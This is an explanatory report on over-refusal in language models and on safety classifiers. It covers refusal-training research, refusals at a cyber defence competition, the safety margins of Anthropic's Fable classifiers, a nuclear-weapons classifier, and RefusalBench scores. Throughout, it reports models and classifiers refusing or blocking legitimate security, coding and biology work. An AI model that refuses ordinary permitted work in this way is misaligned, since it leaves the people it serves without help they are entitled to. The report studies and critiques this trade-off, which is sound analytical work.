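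The harmless examples need to be similar to the harmful ones, but there needn't be many. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general-purpose examples with 248 built from the harmless parts of their harmful requests. One model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with the general examples, but only 1% with the matched ones. With the matched examples, it still refused 59% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, and it complied with 8% of the harmful requests on one test, compared with 1% with the general examples.

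Before any refusal training, Lu and colleagues trained the model's middle layers to push its internal representations of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes apart, so that later training on one would affect the other less. With this step, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of the OR-Bench prompts, up from 34%, while its safety score fell from 95% to 94%. The models lost a little general knowledge, and an AI judge rated the answers of the two larger ones slightly worse.

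These methods all need someone to write pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. That is easy for killing a person and killing a process, but for a HAZOP study or a malware report, whoever writes the pair has to know which details would help an attacker.

### Whether models can tell harm from resemblance

A model might over-refuse because it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, or it might recognize the difference and refuse anyway. These two problems would need different fixes. Researchers have tried to find out which one occurs by examining a model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it reads a request.

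*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' internal states at the last word of the user's request and at the last formatting marker before the answer. At the end of the request, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, and harmless requests that the model went on to refuse lay closer to other harmless requests. Just before the answer, the states grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and those same requests lay with the other refused ones.

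A grouping could be a coincidence, so Zhao and colleagues also altered the states. When they shifted them in the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, the model changed its answer and said that a harmless request could cause harm. When they shifted them in the direction associated with refusal, the model tended to refuse harmless requests but generally still said that they could do no harm. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five families of models.

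Models can still distinguish harmful from harmless requests internally after retraining has weakened their refusals. The newest evidence comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), who studied 138 retrained versions of eight open models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Many of the retrained versions had become worse at refusing. For each original model, they built a "probe", a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal states whether a request is harmful, and applied it unchanged to the retrained versions. Using the internal states at the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. Using the states just before the answer, they typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the versions with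 weakened refusals.

If the same holds for over-refusal, developers could reduce it by tying the decision to refuse more closely to the earlier signal. Making a model more inclined to refuse would then be a poor way to make it safer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this last point. It identifies several internal directions linked to refusal, and strengthening any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The gap between the two refusal rates was widest at moderate strengths and closed at higher ones.

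Some refusals also seem to depend on the task. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a sentence about making a poisonous gas or judging the tone of a violent question. When the model refused directly harmful requests, its internal patterns were similar whatever the subject. When it wrongly refused harmless ones, the patterns differed by task and were close to those for ordinary requests it answered on the same task. A user who asks for a translation is mentioning the alarming sentence, not using it, so these task-specific patterns may reflect the confusion between use and mention that Gligorić and colleagues measured in moderation tools.

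There are reasons to doubt that these signals show an understanding of harm. Cao and colleagues took their harmful requests from collections of blatant ones and their harmless requests from general-purpose collections, so a probe could do well largely by recognising the topic. It did less well on requests from sources outside its training data. Maskey and colleagues found that a probe could distinguish wrongful from correct refusals at the model's very first layer, before much processing, and they suspect it picked up surface differences between their sets of text. Lu and colleagues report that the internal states of recent models still don't reliably separate harmful requests from look-alikes. This is hard to reconcile with the most clear-cut reading of Zhao and colleagues' result, although the two groups used different models and prompts.

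Better use of the internal signal could keep a model from refusing the engineer whose fault tree only sounds alarming, but it wouldn't help the hospital employee whose question matches the attacker's word for word, because the model computes the same numbers for both.

### Refusals at a cyber defence competition

Most over-refusal tests use invented prompts, but Campbell and colleagues used 2,390 real ones, typed by students defending against professional attackers at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The models refused 291 of these prompts (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

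Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities, and 18.9% about responding to incidents. They refused no requests about reading logs, which involves little attack-related language.

Campbell and colleagues also searched the prompts for eleven terms common in descriptions of attacks, and for statements that the user was authorised or belonged to a defending team.

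| Prompts with | Refused | Comparison group | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| An offensive term | 30.5% | No offensive term | 11.2% |
| A statement of authorisation | 21.8% | No such statement | 11.6% |
| Both | 50.0% | An offensive term only | 28.7% |

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports that removing statements of authorisation from prompts lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. The team had a model rewrite the prompts to take out these statements while keeping the technical request. The result surprised them because one of their first hypotheses was that stating authorisation would help.

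Campbell and colleagues then asked what best predicts a refusal. They trained one classifier on the offensive terms and authorisation statements, and another on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The classifier trained on terms and statements scored 0.572, barely better than guessing, and the one trained on embeddings scored 0.827. Refused prompts also clustered together. On average, 32.7% of the ten prompts closest to a refused prompt were also refused, compared with 12.3% for an answered prompt.

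Offensive terms nearly triple the refusal rate but hardly help to predict refusals, because few prompts contained one. The published percentages imply that about 118 prompts did, and these account for only 36 of the 291 refusals. A filter that looked for the eleven terms would miss the other 255, or 88%. This is what one would expect if refusal training had created a region of harm-like text. Alarming words can move a prompt into that region, but most of the prompts in it are there because of their subject and overall meaning.

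The embedding result has other possible explanations. An embedding also reflects the task, the length of the prompt and the writer's style. Students in the same competition may have asked nearly identical questions, and a classifier trained on one can easily predict the response to another. Campbell and colleagues leave open what the boundary represents.

The 50.0% refusal rate is the study's most striking figure, but also its least reliable. Judging from the percentages, only about ten prompts had both an offensive term and a statement of authorisation, and the models refused five of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

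The labels are also rough. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Three of them then read 200 responses, and the search matched their majority verdict 80% of the time. It had flagged half of these responses as refusals, while the readers counted 35%. They conclude that their rates are upper bounds. But the same figures imply that the search also missed refusals in about 5% of the responses it hadn't flagged, and the full data contain seven times as many unflagged responses as flagged ones. If the sample is a fair guide, the errors roughly cancel and the overall rate of 12% is about right, but around a third of the flagged responses weren't refusals, and the search missed a similar number of real ones. Jordan found errors in both directions in newer models too. Searching for refusal phrases gave a rate of 33% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Opus 5, compared with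 21% and 11.5% from two AI judges.

The prompts were sorted into tasks by keyword too, and a prompt that fit several tasks was assigned to the first one on the list. One of the keywords for vulnerability assessment is also one of the eleven offensive terms, so the comparisons by task and by vocabulary partly measure the same thing.

Most of the comparisons are correlations between different prompts. The students wrote their prompts about whatever they were doing, although Campbell and colleagues call the ones without offensive terms "semantically equivalent". Someone who uses the language of attack may be asking for something more useful to an attacker. Every student had a legitimate purpose, but some answers could still have been as useful to an intruder as to a defender. Students may also have mentioned their authorisation when they expected a refusal, in which case the risky request would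 explain both the statement and the refusal.

The rewriting experiment comes closer to showing a cause because it held the task fixed. It is also small, since only about one prompt in twenty included a statement of authorisation. The published example of a rewrite also changes words outside the statement, and the study didn't compare these rewrites with ones that kept the statement, so some of the drop may come from rewording in general. The study is good evidence that a statement of authorisation didn't reliably help with these 2024 models, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

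### Why a claim of good purpose can raise suspicion

A small informal test from 2025 supports the same conclusion as the competition data. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a harmless task in which models had to turn harmful questions into safe ones of the same length and technical level. The experimenter ran 100 items three times on four models, with and without the phrase “for AI safety research”. With the phrase, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave partial or poorer answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasons before it answers, completed the task. The test covered only one phrase and one task, and the four models responded differently, so it can't establish a general rule.

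Campbell and colleagues suggest two explanations for the effect of such statements. A justification may signal to the model that the request is sensitive, since people rarely justify harmless questions. Or models may have learned that people with bad intentions often claim good ones. Either would make suspicion reasonable in a narrow statistical sense, even if nearly everyone who makes the claim is telling the truth.

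Suppose an AI service receives 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and that 30% of the harmful requests and 10% of the legitimate ones include a claim of good purpose. These numbers are invented.

| | With the claim | Without the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 70 |
| Legitimate | 990 | 8,910 |
| Share that is harmful | 2.9% | 0.8% |

Of the 1,020 requests that include the claim, 30 are harmful, or about 2.9%. The claim roughly triples the probability that a request is harmful, from 1%, even though 97% of the people who make it are honest. The change depends on the ratio between the share of harmful requests that include the claim (30%) and the share of harmless ones that do (10%). If only 5% of harmful requests included it, the claim would lower the probability to 0.5%.

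Whether a 2.9% risk justifies a refusal depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. Suppose refusing a legitimate request does 1 unit of damage and answering a harmful one does 50. Answering everyone who makes the claim would then do 30 × 50 = 1,500 units of damage, and refusing them all would do 990, so refusing is better. For requests without the claim, answering would do 3,500 units and refusing would do 8,910, so answering is better. A safeguard that followed this arithmetic would refuse 990 honest people because they explained themselves, and it would still answer 70 of the 100 harmful requests.

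Such a policy also wouldn't stay sensible for long, because honest users who noticed it would stop giving reasons. If the share of legitimate requests with the claim fell from 10% to 5%, the share of requests with the claim that were harmful would rise to 5.7%, making the remaining honest claimants look even worse. People with harmful aims can adapt too, since anyone can type the claim or leave it out. The claim may end up carrying hardly any information.

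A model may also learn a much stronger association between claims of good purpose and harm than real traffic would justify, because it learns from training examples instead. Lu and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 ordinary ones. Suppose again that 30% of the harmful requests include a claim of good purpose. Ordinary training requests are mostly things like recipes and summaries, which nobody needs to justify, so suppose that only one in a thousand includes such a claim. Then 300 of the 320 training requests with the claim, or 94%, would be harmful. The claim would have become a refusal trigger in Xue and colleagues' sense. A student at a defence competition who truthfully said she was authorised would be using a phrase that appeared almost only in harmful training requests.

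Training on legitimate requests that include such claims would weaken the association, but it couldn't make the claims good evidence, because anyone can easily type a false one. A claim is stronger evidence when someone has checked it outside the conversation, as companies do when they offer verified access.

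## How safety classifiers draw the line and why they block benign requests

Developers can add safety classifiers instead of leaving the decision to the model. Classifiers accounted for most of the blocks when Jordan tested Claude Opus 5 on the hard OR-Bench prompts. A developer can revise a classifier without retraining the main model, and Anthropic did this several times for its Claude Fable models in the second half of 2026.

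### From written rules to a score

Building a safety classifier starts with written rules about what to block and allow, which Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution. For the cyber classifiers on Fable 5, Anthropic published a list divided into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems by computer | Block everything |
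| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins); writing exploits | Block until the company can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; installing patches; reading logs; responding to incidents | Allow |

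Anthropic categorizes an activity by weighing what attackers gain from it against what defenders gain. The prohibited category includes some activities that defenders regularly carry out, such as testing whether a program can evade detection software. Anthropic blocks these activities because attackers gain far more from them.

The list includes some safety engineering work. Anthropic puts security assessments of industrial control systems in the high-risk category, including assessments of safety instrumented systems, which automatically shut a plant down when conditions become dangerous. If the red team that reached the imaginary reactor's controller from an office laptop asked for help with that work, Fable 5's classifiers would block the request by design, even though the reactor's owner hired the team. A fault tree for the same reactor isn't on the list, and disaster planning counts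 as benign.

A classifier needs thousands of examples to learn from, not just rules. Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, and using customers' conversations raises privacy problems, so a developer can have a language model write the examples from the rules. The model might write a request for ransomware, a request for help recovering files after a ransomware attack, and many variations of both. Each example gets the label that the rules imply.

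Training then works much as it does for refusals, except that the classifier learns to give harmful examples high scores and benign ones low scores. As with refusals, it can learn to flag benign requests because they resemble harmful ones, and training on carefully matched benign examples helps reduce these errors.

The finished classifier gives every request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it blocks a request. Suppose a classifier scores 100 harmful and 10,000 legitimate cybersecurity requests on a scale from 0 to 1, with these invented results.

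| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1,500 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks 180 more legitimate ones, or 12 for each harmful request caught. Lowering it again to 0.1 catches only 4 more harmful requests and blocks another 1,300 legitimate ones, or 325 for each. The last few harmful requests look so much like ordinary ones that catching them means blocking many legitimate requests too.

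Before release, the developer runs the classifier on prompts with known labels and has testers try to get harmful requests past it. If it blocks too many benign requests or allows too many harmful ones, the developer can move the threshold, but this reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. Improving the rules and examples can reduce both, but takes longer.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds low so that it blocks some probably benign requests as a precaution. It calls these requests a safety margin. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 blocks another 1,300 legitimate requests and 4 harmful ones. According to Anthropic, a request "has to look very clearly safe" to avoid triggering the classifier.

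The margin also limits the damage when someone finds a way around a classifier. Many bypasses unlock only one kind of request. If the classifier blocks a wide range of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such a bypass may unlock only harmless requests. Anthropic believes this was true of every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much larger margin than in any earlier launch. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers because of its hacking abilities. The classifiers had to make that model safe for everyone else. In Anthropic's own tests, which included no attempts to evade the classifiers, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks.

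Anthropic was even stricter about biology. It had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research, and its models had become much better at real scientific work. Without special training for the task, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

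Anthropic could have delayed the model's release until its classifiers were more precise. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that this would probably have taken weeks or months. Releasing earlier gave most users a stronger model sooner, while most of the blocked requests came from biologists and security specialists. These specialists were arguably no worse off than under a delay, since the fallback model was the best one they would have had anyway. That defence is weaker for users whose requests were also blocked by the fallback model's own safeguards, and it weakens over time if competitors offer something better.

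A wide margin also makes "false positive" harder to define. Anthropic uses the term for blocks of requests that its classifiers aren't meant to stop. Penetration testing is on the list of things to stop, so Anthropic counts a block on a penetration tester's request as correct, even if she is doing legitimate work with a client's permission and the block would ordinarily be called a false positive. The company's false positive figures therefore leave out some of the legitimate users it blocks, and changing the list can raise or lower the figures even if the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

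### How the line moved for Claude Fable

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but complaints came quickly. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" caused a fallback the day after the release, although Fable 5 soon answered it normally. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organization SANS Institute, told the security news site CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine incident response and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8.

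Other specialists had similar trouble. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch's interviews, says that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found that even reading a blog post could set off the safeguards. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, complained that Fable 5 treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work when it was just good programming. He suspected the classifier was reacting to keywords.

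Anthropic lists secure coding and incident response as benign, so these were mistakes even by the company's definition. The complaints don't show how common such mistakes were, since people whose requests went through had no reason to post about it. The complaints also don't show that the classifier was matching keywords, because a system that had learned to react to the general subject of security would look much the same to users.

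The complaints are also consistent with the 5% figure. Suppose 3% of sessions involve security work, and 90% of those trigger a fallback, along with 2% of all other sessions. The overall rate would be about 4.6%, even though people who work in security would trigger a fallback almost every time.

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a reported bypass of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cyber classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic said the classifier would also flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how much more often.

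By Anthropic's account, the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Ordinary programmers lost some access so that the company could close a gap it considered minor. The decision is easier to understand because one reported bypass had contributed to taking the model off the market for more than two weeks, while the extra false positives affected many users slightly.

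In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help them study biology, and health workers could get more help with clinical tasks.

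If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to stop, the 85% cut means that at least 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks involved requests the company considers safe to answer. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for how many harmful requests either version missed, so the public cannot tell whether the change let more of them through.

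Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked on Fable 5 and now went to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Some of that work can't avoid dangerous material. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Better-worded rules can separate a student's question about proteins from weapons research, but a toxicologist may need the same information as a poisoner.

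Anthropic eased its cyber restrictions in the next version. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in the summary, but the detailed description gives the figure as around 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These are different measures, because interventions include correct blocks. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let the model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits for them.

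Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of 100 earlier interventions, 40 were for vulnerability searches, 40 were mistakes about ordinary coding, and 20 were for exploits. Allowing all the searches and halving the mistakes would leave 40 interventions, a drop of 60%. A defender checking her own code would be better off, but mistakes about ordinary coding would fall by only 50%.

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks, but still expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. This is possible if better training gives benign requests lower scores, so that fewer of them reach even a low threshold. The classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, and they still redirected penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs.

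Comparing Fable with Mythos gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance, because each pair is the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. A weaker model completed any task that the cyber classifiers interrupted, which probably explains much of the gap. Someone using Fable for ordinary programming could therefore get somewhat worse results without ever asking about security.

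Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The 55% can't be added to the earlier 60%, because the 55% refers to blocked requests and the 60% to cyber interventions per coding session. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), professional work in security and biomedicine still requires Mythos, which organisations have to apply to use.

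The performance gap may have narrowed too, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks. When Anthropic used the same test for Fable 5.1, it reported a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, so the 0.7-point gap could easily be chance. The five-point gap between the earlier pair also came from a different test.

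OpenAI, by contrast, became stricter on biology. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra blocked more of the harmful requests than the previous model, but also more of the legitimate ones. Developers are still adjusting this trade-off, and newer models aren't necessarily more permissive.

### Testing a classifier for nuclear weapons questions

Anthropic has published few error rates for the Fable classifiers, but it published three for an earlier classifier for detecting conversations about developing nuclear weapons. Anthropic built that classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, and the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

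The NNSA and Anthropic could not simply exchange data because they had to protect classified information and users' conversations, respectively. After NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment, the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could disclose, meant to distinguish weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine and policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and generated concerning and benign test prompts. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

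In the test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Anthropic also reported that 96.2% of all its labels were correct. It didn't say how many prompts were benign, but the three figures are enough to work this out. If h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

0.962 = 0.948h + (1 − h), so h = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the test prompts were therefore harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If the total was close to 300, about 220 were harmful and 80 were benign.

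A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign prompts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them (0.963^80). By the usual statistical standard, a perfect score on 80 benign prompts is therefore compatible with any false positive rate from zero to about 3.7%. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but a test of this size can't rule out that it would flag one in thirty.

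The prompts were also synthetic, and Anthropic described them as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, whereas real users' requests are less clear. If the company tested the classifier on the same prompts it had used to refine it, the figures would overstate its performance even more. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) argues that the soundness of any safety claim depends on the quality of the test behind it.

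### When almost every request is harmless

Another problem is that nearly three quarters of the prompts in the nuclear test were harmful, while very few requests in real traffic are. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, 10 million requests include 100 harmful ones. At a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier catches about 95 of them. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate.

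| False positive rate | False alarms per 10 million requests | False alarms for each harmful request caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | About 3,900 |
| 1% | 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | About 100 |
| 0.001% | 100 | About 1 |

The classifier receives about 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so at a false positive rate of 1%, fewer than 1 in 1,000 flags would be correct. The classifier is as accurate as it was in the test, but the test had fewer harmless prompts than harmful ones.

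For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. To demonstrate that rate by the same statistical standard, a developer would need to test about 300,000 benign prompts without a single false positive.

False alarms are less of a problem if most harmless requests are easy to classify, since a nuclear classifier will hardly ever flag a recipe. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 concerns nuclear technology and all the harmful ones are among them. Then 10 million requests include 10,000 about nuclear technology, of which 9,900 are harmless. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of those and nothing else, it produces 99 false alarms, about one for each harmful request it catches. But all 99 affect people with a real interest in the subject, such as nuclear engineers and students. A rate averaged over all traffic would hide this, because 99 false alarms are only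 about 0.001% of all requests.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what happens after a flag. If the classifier blocks requests, a person with a harmless request doesn't get an answer. If it only selects conversations for review, users still get their answers, but reviewers may have to go through a thousand harmless conversations to find a harmful one. Anthropic used the nuclear classifier only for review, to monitor a percentage of Claude traffic.

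A newer monitoring method has a reported false positive rate of exactly 1%. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation straight after answering. The assessment covers whether a request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and why. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

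Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so any mistakes it makes carry over into them. A 1% rate still means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. The priority score makes the method more practical because reviewers can start with the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. It runs too late to stop the answer it assesses, so it can be allowed mistakes that would be intolerable in a classifier that blocks answers.

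### News readers and red-teamers

The nuclear classifier produced false positives when Anthropic ran it on real conversations. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing them. Anthropic didn't publish how many. It had set out to recognise benign discussions of energy, medicine and policy, which may mention weapons far less often than conversations about a current crisis.

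Anthropic corrected these mistakes by adding a second step, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. One conversation about a country's nuclear programme might be the start of something worrying, but if many users ask similar questions about the same events in the same week, they are much more likely to be responding to the news. With this context, the system correctly classified the conversations as harmless.

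A second step can make a high rate of false alarms manageable. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept all the true ones, 1,000 false alarms for each harmful request would become 10. The improvement would probably be smaller, because the two steps may make some of the same mistakes. Reviewing conversations together also takes time, because there must be several to compare. It suits a classifier that monitors traffic, but it doesn't help a user whose question has already been blocked, even if the review later shows that many others were asking the same thing.

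The classifier also flagged prompts from some of Anthropic's own staff as potentially harmful. These were red-teamers who didn't know about the classifier and were testing the company's systems with deliberately concerning prompts. Anthropic counted the flags as correct detections and cited them as evidence that the classifier worked.

Whether the flags were correct depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect. The prompts did contain the content it was looking for, but if it was meant to detect harmful purpose, every flag was a false positive, because the people who wrote the prompts were doing authorised safety work. Anthropic's choice is reasonable, because a classifier that ignored such prompts from Anthropic's staff would also ignore them from someone who wanted a bomb. However, a high detection rate then measures how well a classifier recognises dangerous-looking content, and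 is weak evidence of how many of the people it flags are dangerous.

The episode is fairly weak evidence that the classifier would catch a real weapons programme, because the red-teamers made their prompts concerning on purpose. Anthropic warns, in connection with biology, that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A classifier could catch every undisguised request from a tester and still miss a disguised one from a state laboratory.

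Clearing the news readers and the red-teamers also required different information. Looking at more conversations helped clear the news readers because their questions only shared a topic with weapons development. Doing the same for the red-teamers would probably have made them look worse, since they were sending one concerning prompt after another. Anthropic cleared them because it knew who they were.

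## How well models separate dangerous from legitimate requests in biology and engineering

A model that refused everything would catch every dangerous request and be useless. To find out whether a model can tell dangerous requests from legitimate ones, a tester has to send it both and compare how often it refuses each. Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine, puts the comparison in one number:

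J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of legitimate requests refused

Suppose one model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 80% of legitimate ones. Its J is the difference between those rates, 0.10. Another model refuses 60% of dangerous requests and only 5% of legitimate ones, so its J is 0.55. The first model stops more dangerous requests mainly because it refuses most requests of both kinds. Perfect separation gives a J of 1, and a model that refused at random would score 0 however often it refused. The score falls below 0 if a model refuses legitimate requests more often than dangerous ones.

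On SecureBio's biology test, GPT-6 Astra has a J of 0.78 (82.9% of dangerous requests blocked minus 4.7% of legitimate ones), compared with about 0.65 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By this measure, OpenAI's stricter safeguards were better at separating dangerous requests from legitimate ones, even though they blocked more legitimate requests.

### One protein task with three targets

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to research requests about designing proteins. It contains 47 sets of three prompts that ask for the same kind of work and differ mainly in the target. One set asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. In the benign version the target is a human protein, in the borderline version it comes from the tuberculosis bacterium, and in the dual-use version it is a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates as a potential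 weapon.

In May 2026 the team sent all 141 prompts five times each to 18 leading models and one older open model. Language models from other companies classified the answers. The team also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts, which ask for help making something more dangerous and mention no protective purpose. The text of these prompts has not been published.

Overall refusal rates on the 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows seven of the models, with J worked out first from the dual-use prompts and then from the openly harmful ones.

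| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J (dual-use) | Openly harmful refused | J (openly harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
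| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.00 | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused more prompts than any other model, but it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in overall refusals but had the best separation on the dual-use prompts, with a J of 0.787.

Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of the two versions before it, and it refused more than twice as many benign prompts. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression, which is fair for the users they have in mind. But their test couldn't have shown an improvement on dual-use prompts, because the earlier versions already refused all of them. It also contained no disguised requests, which are one reason developers block a wide margin of benign ones. The live leaderboard for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* later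 added Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 57% of benign prompts and had a J of 0.43, although two of the three judging models had changed by then.

J also gives both error rates equal weight, though few developers would weight them equally. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are dangerous, and the table's dual-use and benign rates apply. Grok 4.20 would miss 18 of the 100 dangerous requests and refuse about 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.6 would miss no dangerous requests and refuse about 3,300 legitimate ones, or roughly 160 more wrongful refusals for each extra dangerous request it stopped. Anyone who thinks a dangerous answer does more than 160 times the damage of a wrongful refusal should prefer Opus 4.6, despite its lower J.

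### Which requests count as dangerous

The larger problem is that the dual-use prompts may not be dangerous. They keep the framing of legitimate research, and a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote or a detection kit, so a biologist who works on antitoxins would count Claude's 100% as a failure. A J based on these prompts measures how strongly a model reacts to the target, not whether it can recognise a harmful purpose.

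The ranking changes a great deal when the openly harmful prompts replace the dual-use ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 0.13 to 0.92 because it helped with most of the research on dangerous targets but refused nearly all the requests to make something worse, which might be exactly what a developer wants. GPT-5.4 Mini falls from 0.38 to 0.06 because it refused 42% of the dual-use prompts but only 11% of the openly harmful ones. The leaderboard uses the openly harmful prompts for its J, so it lists Grok 4.20 at 0.97. But there are only 15 of these prompts, and a model needs little skill to recognise a harmful aim that the user has spelled out.

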